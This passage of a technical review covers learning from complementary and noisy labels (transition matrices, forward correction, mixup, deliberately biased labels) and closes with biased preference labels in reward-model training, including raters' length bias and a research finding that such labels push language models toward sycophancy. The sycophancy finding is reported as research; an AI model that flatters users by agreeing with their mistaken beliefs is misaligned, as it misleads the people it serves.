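Bias can also change the ranking of models. In the four-class example, suppose one network classifies every cat as an airplane and another classifies every cat as a bird. Both are always wrong about cats, but the labels contradict the first network twice as often as the second, so the uniform formula estimates their error rates on cats as 120% and 60%.

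A good log loss doesn't prove that the matrix is right, because a wrong matrix can fit the labels just as well. Even the identity matrix, which treats every complementary label as the true class, can get an excellent score. A few hundred true labels would reveal this mistake.

An unbiased risk estimate that falls below zero during training can also indicate overfitting. Forward correction's loss can't become negative, but we can calculate the lowest average loss that any classifier could reach on new photographs. If the four-class matrix is right, that minimum is 1.04, so a training loss well below it must come from memorization. This check is untested, and it doesn't work with the uniform matrix, because memorizing labels under that matrix can't push the loss below its minimum.

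Validation is easier with ordinary noisy labels. If a fraction δ of the labels are wrong and the errors fall evenly on the other classes, a classifier with accuracy a will agree with

(1 − δ)a + δ(1 − a)/(K − 1)

of the labels. As long as the right class is the most common label, this share rises with accuracy, so we can compare models by their agreement with noisy labels without knowing the matrix. Lv and colleagues chose their settings on held-out noisy labels, for example.

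### Changing the pictures

Data augmentation trains the network on many flipped and cropped versions of each image. To memorize the label "not cat" for one airplane, the network has to give the same answer for all of that airplane's versions, so accidental details of the original pixels become less useful. But augmentation doesn't change the label, so the network can still memorize it by learning to recognize that airplane in all its versions.

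In tests by Wang and colleagues on human labels, augmentation greatly improved forward correction with the empirical matrix. But it raised the best accuracy as well as the final accuracy, so the overfitting gap shrank only from 13.3 to 10.0 points with the ten CIFAR classes and from 7.9 to 4.2 points with the twenty.

Augmentation reduced the gap for Gao and Zhang's weighted loss from 17.8 to 3.0 points on artificial uniform labels, but only from 7.5 to 6.5 points on human labels.

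### Softening the matrix

To combine the stability of the uniform matrix with the higher peak of the empirical one, Wang and colleagues tried a blend,

αT_u + (1 − α)T_e,

where T_u is the uniform matrix, T_e is the empirical one and α is between 0 and 1. They found that forward correction could learn better from a blend, judging by accuracy at the last epoch, and they describe the uniform matrix as a form of regularization. Regularization means restricting a model so that it fits its training data less closely.

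In the four-class example, an equal blend with the uniform matrix lowers the entries for bird and cat in the "not airplane" column from 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.42 and 0.37. Each full update on that label then raises the odds of bird against cat by 14% instead of 25%, so the network in the earlier example would switch to bird at the ninth update instead of the fifth. This suggests that blending helps by delaying the mistake, which gives other photographs of cats more time to influence the network. However, bird still has the largest entry in the column.

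Blending also has a drawback when labels are noisy. The uniform matrix has zeros on its diagonal, so an equal blend assumes half the true error rate, and forward correction then pushes the network harder to fit false labels. The user also has to choose α, which brings back the problem of validation.

Lv and colleagues soften the matrix differently, in a method they call matrix smoothing. They raise every entry to a power β between 0 and 1, then divide each row by its total:

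S[j,k] = T[j,k]^β / (T[j,1]^β + … + T[j,K]^β).

Suppose 60% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The right label is then six times as likely as any particular wrong one, but the smoothed matrix with β = 0.5 reduces this to about 2.4 times. Each label therefore counts as weaker evidence in training, and the network stays closer to its own current prediction. Lv and colleagues argue that this is reasonable early in training, when networks have learned the general pattern but not yet the wrong labels.

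In the CIFAR-10 experiments with the exact matrix, smoothing raised accuracy from 75.93% to 87.60% with 40% wrong labels, and from 62.13% to 78.54% with 60%. Deliberately making the matrix less informative can therefore work better than using the exact one. Smoothing helped even more when the matrix was a poor estimate, raising accuracy from 40.49% to 76.30% with 60% wrong labels. With 100 classes, however, a loss designed to tolerate noise, which needs no matrix, did better than smoothing at the higher noise levels.

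Lv and colleagues also considered averaging the matrix with one whose entries are all equal. They object that this gives impossible labels a positive probability, whereas their own method, which raises each entry to a power, leaves zeros at zero. Their method also did better on uneven noise. The objection is weaker for human complementary labels, because people sometimes give the "impossible" label. If the matrix already contains the measured error rate of 3.93%, and the other entries in the row are equal, their method with β = 0.5 raises the assumed error rate to about 6.3%. This could protect the network from false labels, but Lv and colleagues tested only artificial noisy labels.

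### Reversing steps when the risk turns negative

Ishida and colleagues split the risk given by the unbiased risk estimator into one part for each true class. None of these parts can be negative when calculated from true labels, so a negative part suggests that the network has begun to overfit. They used negative values as a signal to intervene.

Two methods aim to reduce this overfitting. One replaces each negative part of the loss with zero, which stops training from pushing it further down. The other, gradient ascent, checks the parts on every small batch of pictures and reverses the training step for any that have fallen below a threshold, which partly undoes the overfitting. Gradient ascent usually worked better with flexible networks. When the epoch and learning rate were chosen using complementary labels, it reached 36.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 30.8% for forward correction.

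The repaired estimator is unusually stable on human labels if it uses the uniform matrix. On the ten CIFAR classes with three labels per photograph, Wang and colleagues report that its accuracy at the last epoch was 45.97%, the highest of the nine methods they tested. Forward correction with the empirical matrix peaked higher, at 49.76%, but finished at 37.84%. Someone who can't stop training at the right time might prefer the repaired estimator for ten classes. On twenty classes with one label per photograph, it finished at 7.59%, while forward correction with the empirical matrix finished at 16.14%.

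Forward correction can't use this repair directly, because its loss gives no such signal.

### Giving each picture more labels

As shown earlier, additional labels raised forward correction's accuracy on the ten human-labeled CIFAR classes but did not close its overfitting gap. The weighted loss's best accuracy also rose, from 34.55% to 47.46%, but its gap grew from 6.5 to 8.4 points. The network can still memorize a fixed set of three labels, so early stopping remains useful.

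### Blending similar pictures

A method called mixup changes the labels as well as the pictures. It might combine 70% of one photograph with 30% of another, pixel by pixel, and weight the losses on their two labels in the same proportions. The pairs and proportions keep changing, so the network rarely trains on the same combination twice.

Ordinary mixup creates false complementary labels. If we blend an airplane labeled "not cat" with a cat, the result is partly a cat but still carries the label "not cat". *Intra-Cluster Mixup* (Mai and Lin, 2025) found that this introduced 15.8% noise on CIFAR-10 with artificial labels. Using the true labels to avoid such pairs raised accuracy by 7 points. Blending only pictures of the same class was 11 points better than blending only pictures of different classes, even when neither produced false labels.

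Since the true classes are unknown in practice, Mai and Lin group similar pictures into clusters (50 in the main experiments), using features from a network trained without labels, and blend only pictures from the same cluster. On handwritten digits, this reduced the added noise from 16.2% to under 1%. The reduction was smaller on CIFAR, where the clusters match the classes less well.

The table shows the accuracy on human complementary labels for the CIFAR photographs.

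| Method and number of classes | No blending | Ordinary mixup | Blending within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward correction, 10 classes | 42.98% | 42.38% | 58.97% |
| Loss −log(1 − p[k]), 10 classes | 37.59% | 42.96% | 56.63% |
| Forward correction, 20 classes | 21.10% | 21.48% | 35.94% |
| Loss −log(1 − p[k]), 20 classes | 8.53% | 9.13% | 11.26% |

These gains are much larger than those from choosing the right matrix on ten classes. They probably arise because blending breaks the link between a picture and its one fixed label, and lets similar pictures share labels. If one airplane is labeled "not cat" and a similar one is labeled "not truck", the network learns from both that airplanes are neither. Mai and Lin also found that clustering brought the training signal closer to the one from true labels, with less bias and less variance than under ordinary mixup.

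Knowledge of the label bias still seems to matter. Without blending, forward correction's accuracy on twenty classes is close to what Wang and colleagues obtained with the empirical matrix and far above what they obtained with the uniform matrix, so forward correction probably used information about the bias. Blending within clusters then raised its accuracy by 14.8 points, compared with 2.7 points for the loss that ignores the matrix.

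The main results give one accuracy for each method, so they don't show whether the overfitting gap shrank. The method reduced the accuracy of simpler models on pictures of clothes, and it improved forward correction only a little when some classes had far more pictures than others. With a tenfold difference between the largest and smallest of ten classes, accuracy on human labels rose from 12.07% to 18.23%, while ordinary mixup reached 17.06%. Clustering might reinforce mistakes that annotators make on a whole group of similar pictures, since those pictures would share their wrong labels.

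### Starting from pretrained features

Another way to prevent memorization is to train fewer parameters. Feng and colleagues first trained a network without labels to extract useful features from pictures. They then froze it and trained only a linear classifier on top, using forward correction and mixup. The classifier has too few parameters to memorize thousands of labels. In a second version, they kept training the pretrained network along with the classifier.

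The table compares both versions with other methods. The first four columns of results are for CIFAR-10 with evenly spread label noise. Clothing1M contains about a million photographs of clothes with real labeling errors.

| Method | 20% noise | 50% noise | 80% noise | 90% noise | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.8% | 79.4% | 62.9% | 42.7% | 69.03% |
| Forward correction | 86.8% | 79.8% | 63.3% | 42.9% | 69.84% |
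| Mixup without correction | 95.6% | 87.1% | 71.6% | 52.2% | 71.29% |
| Forward correction, mixup, frozen features | 88.1% | 87.3% | 85.6% | 82.5% | 61.85% |
| Forward correction, mixup, trainable features | 95.6% | 88.8% | 78.5% | 68.5% | 72.24% |
| DivideMix | 96.1% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 76.0% | 74.76% |

Frozen features were especially useful with extreme noise. At 90% noise, they nearly doubled the accuracy of plain forward correction and beat DivideMix. But a frozen network can't adapt if its features don't suit the task. On Clothing1M, forward correction with frozen features did worse than training with no correction.

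Feng and colleagues conclude that forward correction can be competitive if training keeps it from overfitting. But its noise matrix may have contributed little at 50% noise, where frozen features raised accuracy from 79.8% to 87.3% and mixup alone, with no matrix, reached 87.1%. In a separate comparison on frozen features, forward correction improved accuracy, mainly at high noise levels, and made the classifier's confidence more realistic at every noise level.

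### Is it better to select labels or correct for them?

Sample selection identifies labels that are probably right, instead of modeling how labels go wrong. Because networks tend to learn the general pattern first, a label with a small loss early in training is more likely to be correct. Co-teaching trains mainly on such labels. DivideMix also uses the remaining pictures, but replaces their labels with the networks' predictions.

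DivideMix provides the best evidence for selection. It beat plain forward correction by 14.8 points on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise and by 4.9 points on Clothing1M. But it also uses two networks and mixup, and Feng and colleagues point out that forward correction could use such additions too.

Simpler selection methods don't consistently beat correction. Feng and colleagues found that Co-teaching beat forward correction by 85.7% to 79.8% on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, but in similar experiments by Lin and colleagues, forward correction won by 77.58% to 75.55%. When Lin and colleagues trained and validated on Clothing1M using only noisy labels, forward correction reached 71.27% and Co-teaching 60.15%. This is good evidence for correction under realistic conditions, because no true labels were used to choose the settings.

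It is also possible to combine the two approaches. Lin and colleagues keep forward correction but give less weight to examples with a large loss. The weight of each example is

1 + 2α × (average loss − loss on this example),

where α is a small number. If α is 0.1 and the average loss is 1, an example with a loss of 3 has a weight of 0.6, and one with a loss of 0.2 has a weight of 1.16. Unlike strict selection, this keeps some information from difficult examples whose labels are right. With 100 classes and 50% evenly spread noise, it raised forward correction's accuracy from 44.53% to 54.10%. It made almost no difference when each class's errors all went to one other class.

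In the earlier experiment by Feng and colleagues, with up to ten labels per picture, forward correction with the exact matrix never quite matched the accuracy of perfect selection, but its confidence was more realistic. The comparison gives selection an advantage, because knowing which individual labels are right is far more informative than knowing how often labels are wrong.

None of these comparisons used complementary labels, for which selection is harder. Suppose a network classifies 38% of photographs correctly among ten classes, 3.93% of the labels are false, and the true labels are spread evenly. The labels will contradict the network's prediction on about 8% of the photographs. Only about a fifth of those contradicting labels are false. The rest are true and show where the network is wrong, so discarding every contradicting label would remove more than four useful labels for every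 false one.

Better selection could help, because removing the false labels from the ten-class human data recovered most of the lost accuracy. But selection can't replace the matrix when the bias is informative, as it seems to be on the twenty human-labeled CIFAR classes. Even a perfect filter for false labels would leave the annotators' preferences in the data, and the algorithm would have to account for them.

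## Can bias in the labels be an advantage?

Bias can make weak labels more useful, because a label that annotators give mainly to a few classes narrows down the true class more than one they spread evenly. Mai and colleagues used this idea to design a way of collecting labels that raised forward correction's accuracy from 65% to 81% on ten classes and from 6% to 47% on a hundred. But a computer model produced their labels, and people's own bias is weaker and may be of a less useful kind.

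### How much a biased label reveals

Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the true class remains once we know the weak label. If the classes have probabilities P[1], …, P[K] given the label, the remaining uncertainty in bits is

−(P[1] log₂ P[1] + … + P[K] log₂ P[K]).

Entropy is zero when only one class is possible and largest when all classes are equally likely. With four equally common classes, it is 2 bits before anyone gives a label.

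Suppose a photograph is labeled "not airplane". Under the uniform matrix, the other three classes are equally likely, and 1.58 bits of uncertainty remain. Under the biased four-class matrix, annotators give this label to 20% of automobiles, 40% of cats and 50% of birds. The photograph then has an 18% chance of showing an automobile, 36% a cat and 45% a bird, which leaves 1.49 bits. Averaged over all four labels, the biased matrix leaves 1.50 bits, so a label supplies about 0.50 bits on average, compared with 0.42 under the uniform matrix.

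Stronger bias can make a label identify the true class exactly. If annotators always said "not cat" of airplanes, "not bird" of automobiles, "not airplane" of cats and "not automobile" of birds, every label would be true, and any algorithm with the matrix could work out the class from it. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) makes a similar point about noisy labels, which remain informative unless they are statistically independent of the true ones. With two classes, even labels that are always wrong lose no information, because swapping them gives the true labels.

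However, more information per label does not always make a problem easier to learn. Suppose that workers labeling the ten CIFAR classes always name an animal for a vehicle and a vehicle for an animal, choosing evenly within that category. Each label then carries 0.97 bits, more than six times as much as a uniform one. But all four vehicles have the same row in the matrix, as do all six animals, so an algorithm cannot learn to tell classes within a category apart, however many of these labels it has. It could average at most 20% accuracy, whereas with enough uniform labels it could learn every class.

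The four-class matrix has a mild version of this problem. The total variation distance between its airplane and cat rows is 0.6, compared with 0.33 under the uniform matrix. However, its cat and bird rows are only 0.3 apart. The bias therefore makes vehicles much easier to tell from animals, but cats slightly harder to tell from birds.

*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) notes that the data processing inequality shows that corrupted data cannot be better than clean data, but does not rank two kinds of corruption, so it cannot settle which matrix is better. The paper suggests a coefficient that measures how far a matrix shrinks the differences between distributions. For a transition matrix, the coefficient equals the largest distance between any two rows, which is 0.6 for the biased matrix and 0.33 for the uniform one. The higher value also favors the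 biased matrix, but the coefficient depends only on the most distinct pair of classes and does not account for the cats and birds.

### Choosing the bias on purpose

After their synthetic experiments, Yu and colleagues recommended using only a few complementary labels for each class. Mai and colleagues turned this advice into a collection procedure, which they first tested with known true classes. For each class, a computer drew four wrong classes at random and offered the same four for every picture of that class. The CLImage procedure drew new options for every picture.

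That version can't be used in practice because it requires the true labels, so the practical version replaces classes with clusters. SimSiam, an encoder network trained without labels, turns each picture into a list of features, and a standard algorithm groups similar pictures into as many clusters as there are classes. The computer draws four class names for each cluster. LLaVA then receives each picture with its cluster's four names, in shuffled order, and picks one that does not apply. The researchers estimate the transition matrix from five true labels per class and train with forward correction or a similar method.

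For example, suppose a cluster is mostly airplanes and its four options are frog, truck, deer and ship. If LLaVA usually answers "not frog", that label becomes evidence for an airplane, although it is equally true of a ship.

The computer picks the four options without access to the true class, so they can include it, but few labels were false. The error rate was 0.23% on the ten CIFAR classes and 0.006% on 200 classes from Tiny ImageNet. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because with 200 classes a random choice among four random names would be wrong only 0.5% of the time.

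On the ten CIFAR classes, the most common label appeared almost 5,000 times as often as the rarest. In the larger datasets, LLaVA never chose some classes. Yu and colleagues had warned that an algorithm cannot learn a class that never appears as a label, but overall accuracy still rose steeply on these datasets. An algorithm can recognize a class that never appears as a label if that class's row in the matrix differs enough from the others.

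### Accuracy with the designed labels

The table shows the accuracy of forward correction with labels from different sources. The last row shows ordinary training on LLaVA's attempts to name the true class.

| Source of labels | CIFAR, 10 classes | CIFAR, 20 classes | CIFAR, 100 classes | Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, uniform | 64.99% | 20.50% | 5.53% | 4.00% |
| People, random options (CLImage) | 39.25% | 19.82% | – | – |
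| LLaVA, random options | 56.58% | 25.35% | – | – |
| LLaVA, fixed options for each cluster | 81.23% | 50.84% | 46.70% | 32.15% |
| LLaVA naming the true class | 85.09% | 33.19% | 36.49% | 16.54% |

The designed labels beat every other kind of complementary label. The figures for uniform labels with 10 and 20 classes also appear in *libcll*, which calculates its matrices from the true labels. If the figures come from the same runs, the uniform baseline used the exact matrix while the designed labels used only an estimate, so the difference in matrices did not favor the designed labels.

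Asking LLaVA for the true class worked better than asking it to reject one of four classes when there were ten classes, but worse on the larger sets. Mai and colleagues explain that choosing among many similar classes is hard for the model, while rejecting one of four is easy. The comparison is not quite even, because ordinary training had neither the clusters nor the five true labels per class. A stronger model might also name the classes well enough to reverse the result on the larger sets.

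The 100-class result depends heavily on the number of clusters, the wording of the question and the image model. Accuracy fell from 46.70% to 36.98% with 150 clusters instead of 100, and by about eight points when the researchers reworded the question. With four other image models in place of LLaVA, accuracy was between 36% and 39%. The 46.70% figure therefore seems to be a favorable case, though even 36% is more than six times the accuracy with uniform labels.

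Some algorithms did worse with the designed labels. The version of the unbiased risk estimator that reverses training steps fell in accuracy from 57.37% to 45.65% on ten classes, and from 13.61% to 5.05% on twenty, which is about chance. This is probably because the estimator gives rare labels extra weight. On ten classes, the rarest label appeared at most ten times among the 50,000 training images.

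Methods that do not model the bias also failed. On twenty classes, accuracy with the order-preserving loss fell from 20.71% with uniform labels to 5.48% with designed ones. The accuracy of SCARCE, a method that assumes the choice of label depends on neither the picture nor its class, fell from 17.53% to 5.02%. Strong bias is therefore useful only to an algorithm that can exploit it, and among the methods tested, mainly forward correction and its close relatives could.

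### How much of the gain comes from the encoder?

Mai and colleagues checked whether the gain came from LLaVA's preferences. Using 20 classes and known true labels, they replaced LLaVA with a rule that picked evenly among the four fixed options. Forward correction scored 69.80% with the rule and 68.89% with LLaVA, so LLaVA's preferences were not the main cause.

In the same result, the rule did not use the pictures, so all the information its labels carried about the class came from the sets of options, which the computer had assigned using the true classes.

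In the practical version, the options reveal the cluster instead. The encoder already identifies the cluster from the picture, so a label partly repeats that information. The five true labels per class then connect the clusters to class names through the transition matrix. LLaVA's answers could therefore add very little. This could be tested by replacing them with random choices from each cluster's four options. If accuracy stayed near 81%, the encoder and the few true labels would explain most of the result. Mai and colleagues tried random choice only with known classes.

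Their comparison of encoders shows that the clusters matter a great deal. On ten classes, the labels carried 1.28 bits of information with SimSiam and 0.39 to 0.43 bits with three other encoders, though the error rate was below 0.5% in every case. Accuracy was also highest with SimSiam. Mai and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the strength of the bias. But a better encoder puts more pictures of a class into one cluster, which both strengthens the bias and reveals more about the class, so the comparison cannot separate these two effects.

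The researchers also tested whether the five true labels per class would be more useful as training examples. They trained on these labels directly, together with artificial uniform labels, and report that the designed labels did better by 2.2 to 5.0 points. However, this baseline used an 18-layer network, while the designed-label figures in the comparison came from a 34-layer one. The table uses their 18-layer results in both rows.

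| Training labels | CIFAR, 10 classes | CIFAR, 20 classes | CIFAR, 100 classes | Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform labels and five true labels per class | 77.93% | 45.99% | 44.52% | 27.18% |
| Designed labels | 78.79% | 47.68% | 44.81% | 31.13% |

On the three CIFAR datasets, the lead shrinks to between 0.3 and 1.7 points. With the same number of true labels, most of the improvement over plain uniform labels would be available without designing any bias. This baseline needs to be replicated, though, because it is surprising that 500 true labels could raise accuracy from about 6% to 45% on 100 classes.

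### Does the error bound explain the gain?

Mai and colleagues support their design with a lower limit on the error rate of any classifier:

error rate ≥ (H − I − 1) / log₂(K − 1).

Here H is the conditional entropy of the true class given the weak label, and I is the information that the picture gives about the class. The paper argues that biased labels reduce H and therefore lower the limit.

The limit is uninformative for clear pictures, which the paper does not check. Ten equally common classes have an entropy of 3.32 bits, so I is close to 3.32 if a picture nearly determines its class. H is 3.17 for uniform labels and 2.20 for the designed ones. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of −36% with uniform labels and −67% with designed labels. Any classifier meets both limits, because an error rate can't be negative.

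This can happen even when the pictures are not perfectly clear. H can never exceed the entropy of the classes, so the limit is negative whenever a picture leaves less than 1 bit of uncertainty about its class. A network that Yu and colleagues trained on true labels classified 90.78% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. By Fano's inequality, on which the limit is based, those pictures leave at most 0.74 bits of uncertainty about their class.

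Even a positive limit would not explain the improvement, because it holds for every classifier regardless of its training labels and does not depend on the number of training examples. Reducing the limit rules out fewer possible error values, but does not mean that the actual error will be smaller.

The measured entropies are more useful because they can be compared directly with accuracy. Across the designed datasets, Mai and colleagues found that lower conditional entropy went with higher accuracy. But this pattern did not hold for bias that nobody designed. On ten classes, LLaVA's labels with random options carried 0.30 bits of information, twice as much as uniform labels, yet forward correction was 8 points less accurate with LLaVA's labels. This may be because LLaVA's bias, as in the vehicle and animal example, mainly separated classes that were already easy to tell apart.

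### Designed bias and people's own bias

People's labels carry much less information than the designed ones. The table compares the four kinds of label on the ten CIFAR classes. The imbalance ratio is the frequency of the most common label divided by that of the rarest.

| Source of labels | False labels | Imbalance ratio | Information per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, uniform | 0% | about 1 | 0.15 bits |
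| People, random options | 3.93% | 1.56 | 0.08 bits |
| LLaVA, random options | 0.24% | 3.26 | 0.30 bits |
| LLaVA, fixed options for each cluster | 0.23% | 4,966.5 | 1.12 bits |

People's bias seems to add information. On ten classes, if the same share of human labels were false but everything else were even, each label would carry only about 0.04 bits, and the bias roughly doubles that. On twenty classes, the bias raises the information per label from about 0.01 to 0.05 bits. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the empirical matrix improved forward correction's best accuracy only a little on ten classes but greatly on twenty. But on both datasets, the noise destroys more information than the bias adds.

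Removing the noise can help as much as designing the bias. Mai, Lin and Nguyen (2026), in *CAVA*, used 2,000 pictures with true labels to find human complementary labels that were probably false. If the label "not cat" is false, the picture shows a cat, so they used these labels as true labels in a separate part of the training. With forward correction for the remaining labels, accuracy reached 77.87% on the human-labeled CIFAR data with ten classes and 43.67% on the data with twenty. When they chose the labels to move with an adapted version of an older method, which treats "not cat" as if it meant "cat", accuracy was only 31.28% and 14.89%.

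On ten classes, deleting the suspect labels was enough to raise accuracy with the loss −log(1 − p[k]), which uses no matrix, from 42.36% to 79.63%, close to the result with designed labels. This was accuracy at the last epoch, so the remaining human bias did not cause severe overfitting with that loss. On twenty classes, deletion raised accuracy with the same loss only from 7.71% to 10.78%.

These gains are optimistic for someone without true labels, because the main experiments found false labels using features from a network trained on the true labels of the same pictures. The 2,000 true labels would also be useful on their own, since ordinary training on that many reached 71.52% on CIFAR-10. *CAVA* still describes current complementary-label methods as working only up to about 20 classes, although two of its three authors also worked on the 100- and 200-class experiments.

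The matrix is also easier to obtain when the bias is designed than when it comes from people's habits. If a computer assigns the options by true class and picks evenly among them, every entry of the matrix is known. With clusters and LLaVA, the researchers still have to estimate it, but in experiments by Yu and colleagues, estimating the matrix reduced accuracy much less under strong bias than under mild bias, which is closer to what people produce.

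A carefully designed bias might also reduce overfitting. If an annotator chose evenly among four fixed options for each class, every nonzero entry in the matrix would be 1/4. All the classes that could have produced a label would then tie for the largest entry in its column, as they do under the uniform matrix, so memorizing the label should do little harm. With twenty classes, a designed label would also narrow the candidates to about five, compared with 19 for a uniform label. Nobody has tested whether such a design reduces overfitting, and LLaVA's uneven choices would break the ties. Mai and colleagues show that accuracy peaks sooner with their labels than with uniform ones, but they do not report an overfitting gap.

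They also did not test the procedure on people. Workers who saw the same four names on every picture in a cluster might stop looking and click the same name each time. If the true class was not among the options, their labels would all be true but would indicate only which cluster the picture was in. An experiment could give some workers fixed options and others random ones for the same pictures, then compare the error rates, the matrices, and the accuracy at the best and last epochs.

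## Does the same happen with the preference labels used to train language models?

Corrections for biased preference labels also fall short, but usually for a different reason. Many assume that a fixed share of the labels is wrong. Even an accurate share doesn't account for a habit such as favoring long answers, so the correction leaves that bias in place. Methods that model length directly remove more of the bias, though some overcorrect. A preference for agreement is harder to remove.

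A preference label records which of two answers to a prompt a rater thinks is better. It is a weak label because it gives only the order of the answers, not how good each one is. The rater may also pick the worse answer or, if the form doesn't allow ties, choose arbitrarily between equally good answers.

Developers use these labels to fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

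σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training lowers the average of −log σ(d), where d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The developers then train a language model to write high-scoring answers, or have it write several answers and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-N). Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and applies the same loss to the language model, scoring an answer by how much training has raised its probability.

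### Which answers do raters favor?

Raters tend to choose longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used conversations collected by the AI company Anthropic, and the chosen answer was the longer one in 58% of its test pairs. The difference in average length was small in the data for *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), where chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But the human annotators for *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, favored the longer answer only when the difference in length was moderate, and favored the shorter one when it was very large.

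Longer answers may also be better. In the original comparisons for *JudgmentBench* (2026), the answer designed to be better was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. The researchers later reversed the lengths and collected 300 new judgments. They still couldn't separate length bias from quality, because rewriting an answer to a new length can change its content.

The second tendency is to favor answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) described pairs of answers by 23 features and used a regression to predict which answer the rater chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters also favored truthful answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a weaker pattern in three datasets. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and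 the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

The rater may not be the user who wrote the prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that raters may like a supportive tone, or may share the user's mistake and so prefer the answer that matches their belief. If the second explanation matters, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. They do not test this conjecture.

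### Correcting for a fixed rate of flipped labels

The first way to model bad preference labels is to assume that each one is reversed with probability ε, whatever the answers contain. The transition matrix then has 1 − ε in both diagonal cells and ε in the other two. Forward correction replaces σ(d) in the loss with

(1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, instead use an unbiased loss, which they call rDPO. If ℓ(d) = −log σ(d) is the ordinary loss, theirs is

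[(1 − ε)ℓ(d) − εℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

These weights come from the inverse of the two-class matrix, so rDPO is a version of the unbiased risk estimator and shares its weakness. Its loss simplifies to ℓ(d) − εd/(1 − 2ε), which has no lower limit. Forward correction's loss can't fall below −log(1 − ε).

rDPO did not show this weakness in a favorable test. Chowdhury and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons to train a small language model to write positive film reviews, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. With the correct flip rate, rDPO's average reward was 0.99 after both 200 and 1,000 steps, while ordinary DPO's fell from 0.93 to 0.88. But 1,000 steps were only 1.6 passes through the data, which left little time for late overfitting.

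Recovery was less complete in a harder test. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) randomly flipped some of the labels on about 20,000 comparisons, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on them for two epochs. The table shows how often a separate reward model preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, so 50% means equally good.

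| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no correction | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO, true flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Smoothed labels, true flip rate | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Separate weight for each comparison | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Smoothing uses the loss (1 − ε)ℓ(d) + εℓ(−d), which stops the model's confidence in any label from approaching 100%. Luo and colleagues' own method, the last one, gives less weight to comparisons whose labels strongly conflict with the model's predictions. It also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped (52.8%), so its advantage doesn't come only from handling the artificial errors.

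The remaining loss with rDPO may not be overfitting. According to Chowdhury and colleagues' theory, when a share ε of the labels is flipped, learning takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as with correct labels, or 6.25 times as much when 30% are flipped. Luo and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed, so some loss was to be expected even with a perfect correction.

### Why a flip rate misses systematic errors

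Suppose raters pick the better answer 95% of the time when it is the longer one, but only 45% of the time when it is the shorter one. If both cases are equally common, 30% of the labels are wrong, so ε = 0.3 is correct on average. With unlimited data, either correction turns an observed preference p into

(p − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

When the better answer is shorter, this lowers 45% to 37.5%, so the reward model becomes more confident in the worse answer even though the flip rate is correct.

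This happens for any flip rate below one half. The correction moves every preference further from 50% and never across it, so with unlimited data it cannot change which answer wins. With small samples it can still help, because it changes how strongly each comparison influences training.

Luo and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this. In one version, they made label flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference, as length might be. They measured the angle between the learned and true preferences. The angle error was 0.592 with rDPO and 0.591 without correction, compared with 0.153 when the labels were correct. Their own method reduced it only to 0.566. rDPO lowered the overall error from 0.666 to 0.556, so it improved the estimated strength of the preferences but not their direction.

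A two-class matrix cannot represent length bias. The labels A and B are assigned to the answers arbitrarily, so "A is better" and "B is better" have the same error rate unless raters favor a position on the screen. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore lets the flip probability vary between comparisons. Luo and colleagues point out that this approach is consistent only if its model of the flips is correct. The same problem arises when every picture has its own transition matrix.

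### Giving length its own term

The second way to model the bias is to include its cause in the reward:

P(A preferred) = σ(q(A) − q(B) + b × [length(A) − length(B)]).

Here q is the quality score and b is the bonus that raters give for each extra word. Developers use only q to train the language model. The simplest version, a length penalty, subtracts a constant times the length from a trained reward model's score. Another version, ODIN, trains a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality.

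Both versions assume a straight-line relation between length and reward, but Zhao and colleagues found that the reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens (words or parts of words), after which the curve flattened. Their method, FiMi-RM, fits a small network to this curve and trains the reward model to predict the human labels while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve. Training alternates between the two networks.

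They measured the remaining bias by splitting the test pairs according to whether raters had chosen the longer or the shorter answer. A reward model that relies on length does much better on the pairs where raters chose the longer one.

| Reward model and correction | Accuracy, longer answer chosen | Accuracy, shorter answer chosen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 80.72% | 56.88% | 23.84 |
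| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 79.76% | 59.01% | 20.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 78.61% | 59.50% | 19.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 73.60% | 65.70% | 7.90 |
| Gemma2-9B, none | 80.86% | 47.63% | 33.23 |
| Gemma2-9B, length penalty | 79.41% | 51.81% | 27.60 |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 76.81% | 56.69% | 20.12 |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 69.07% | 66.38% | 2.69 |

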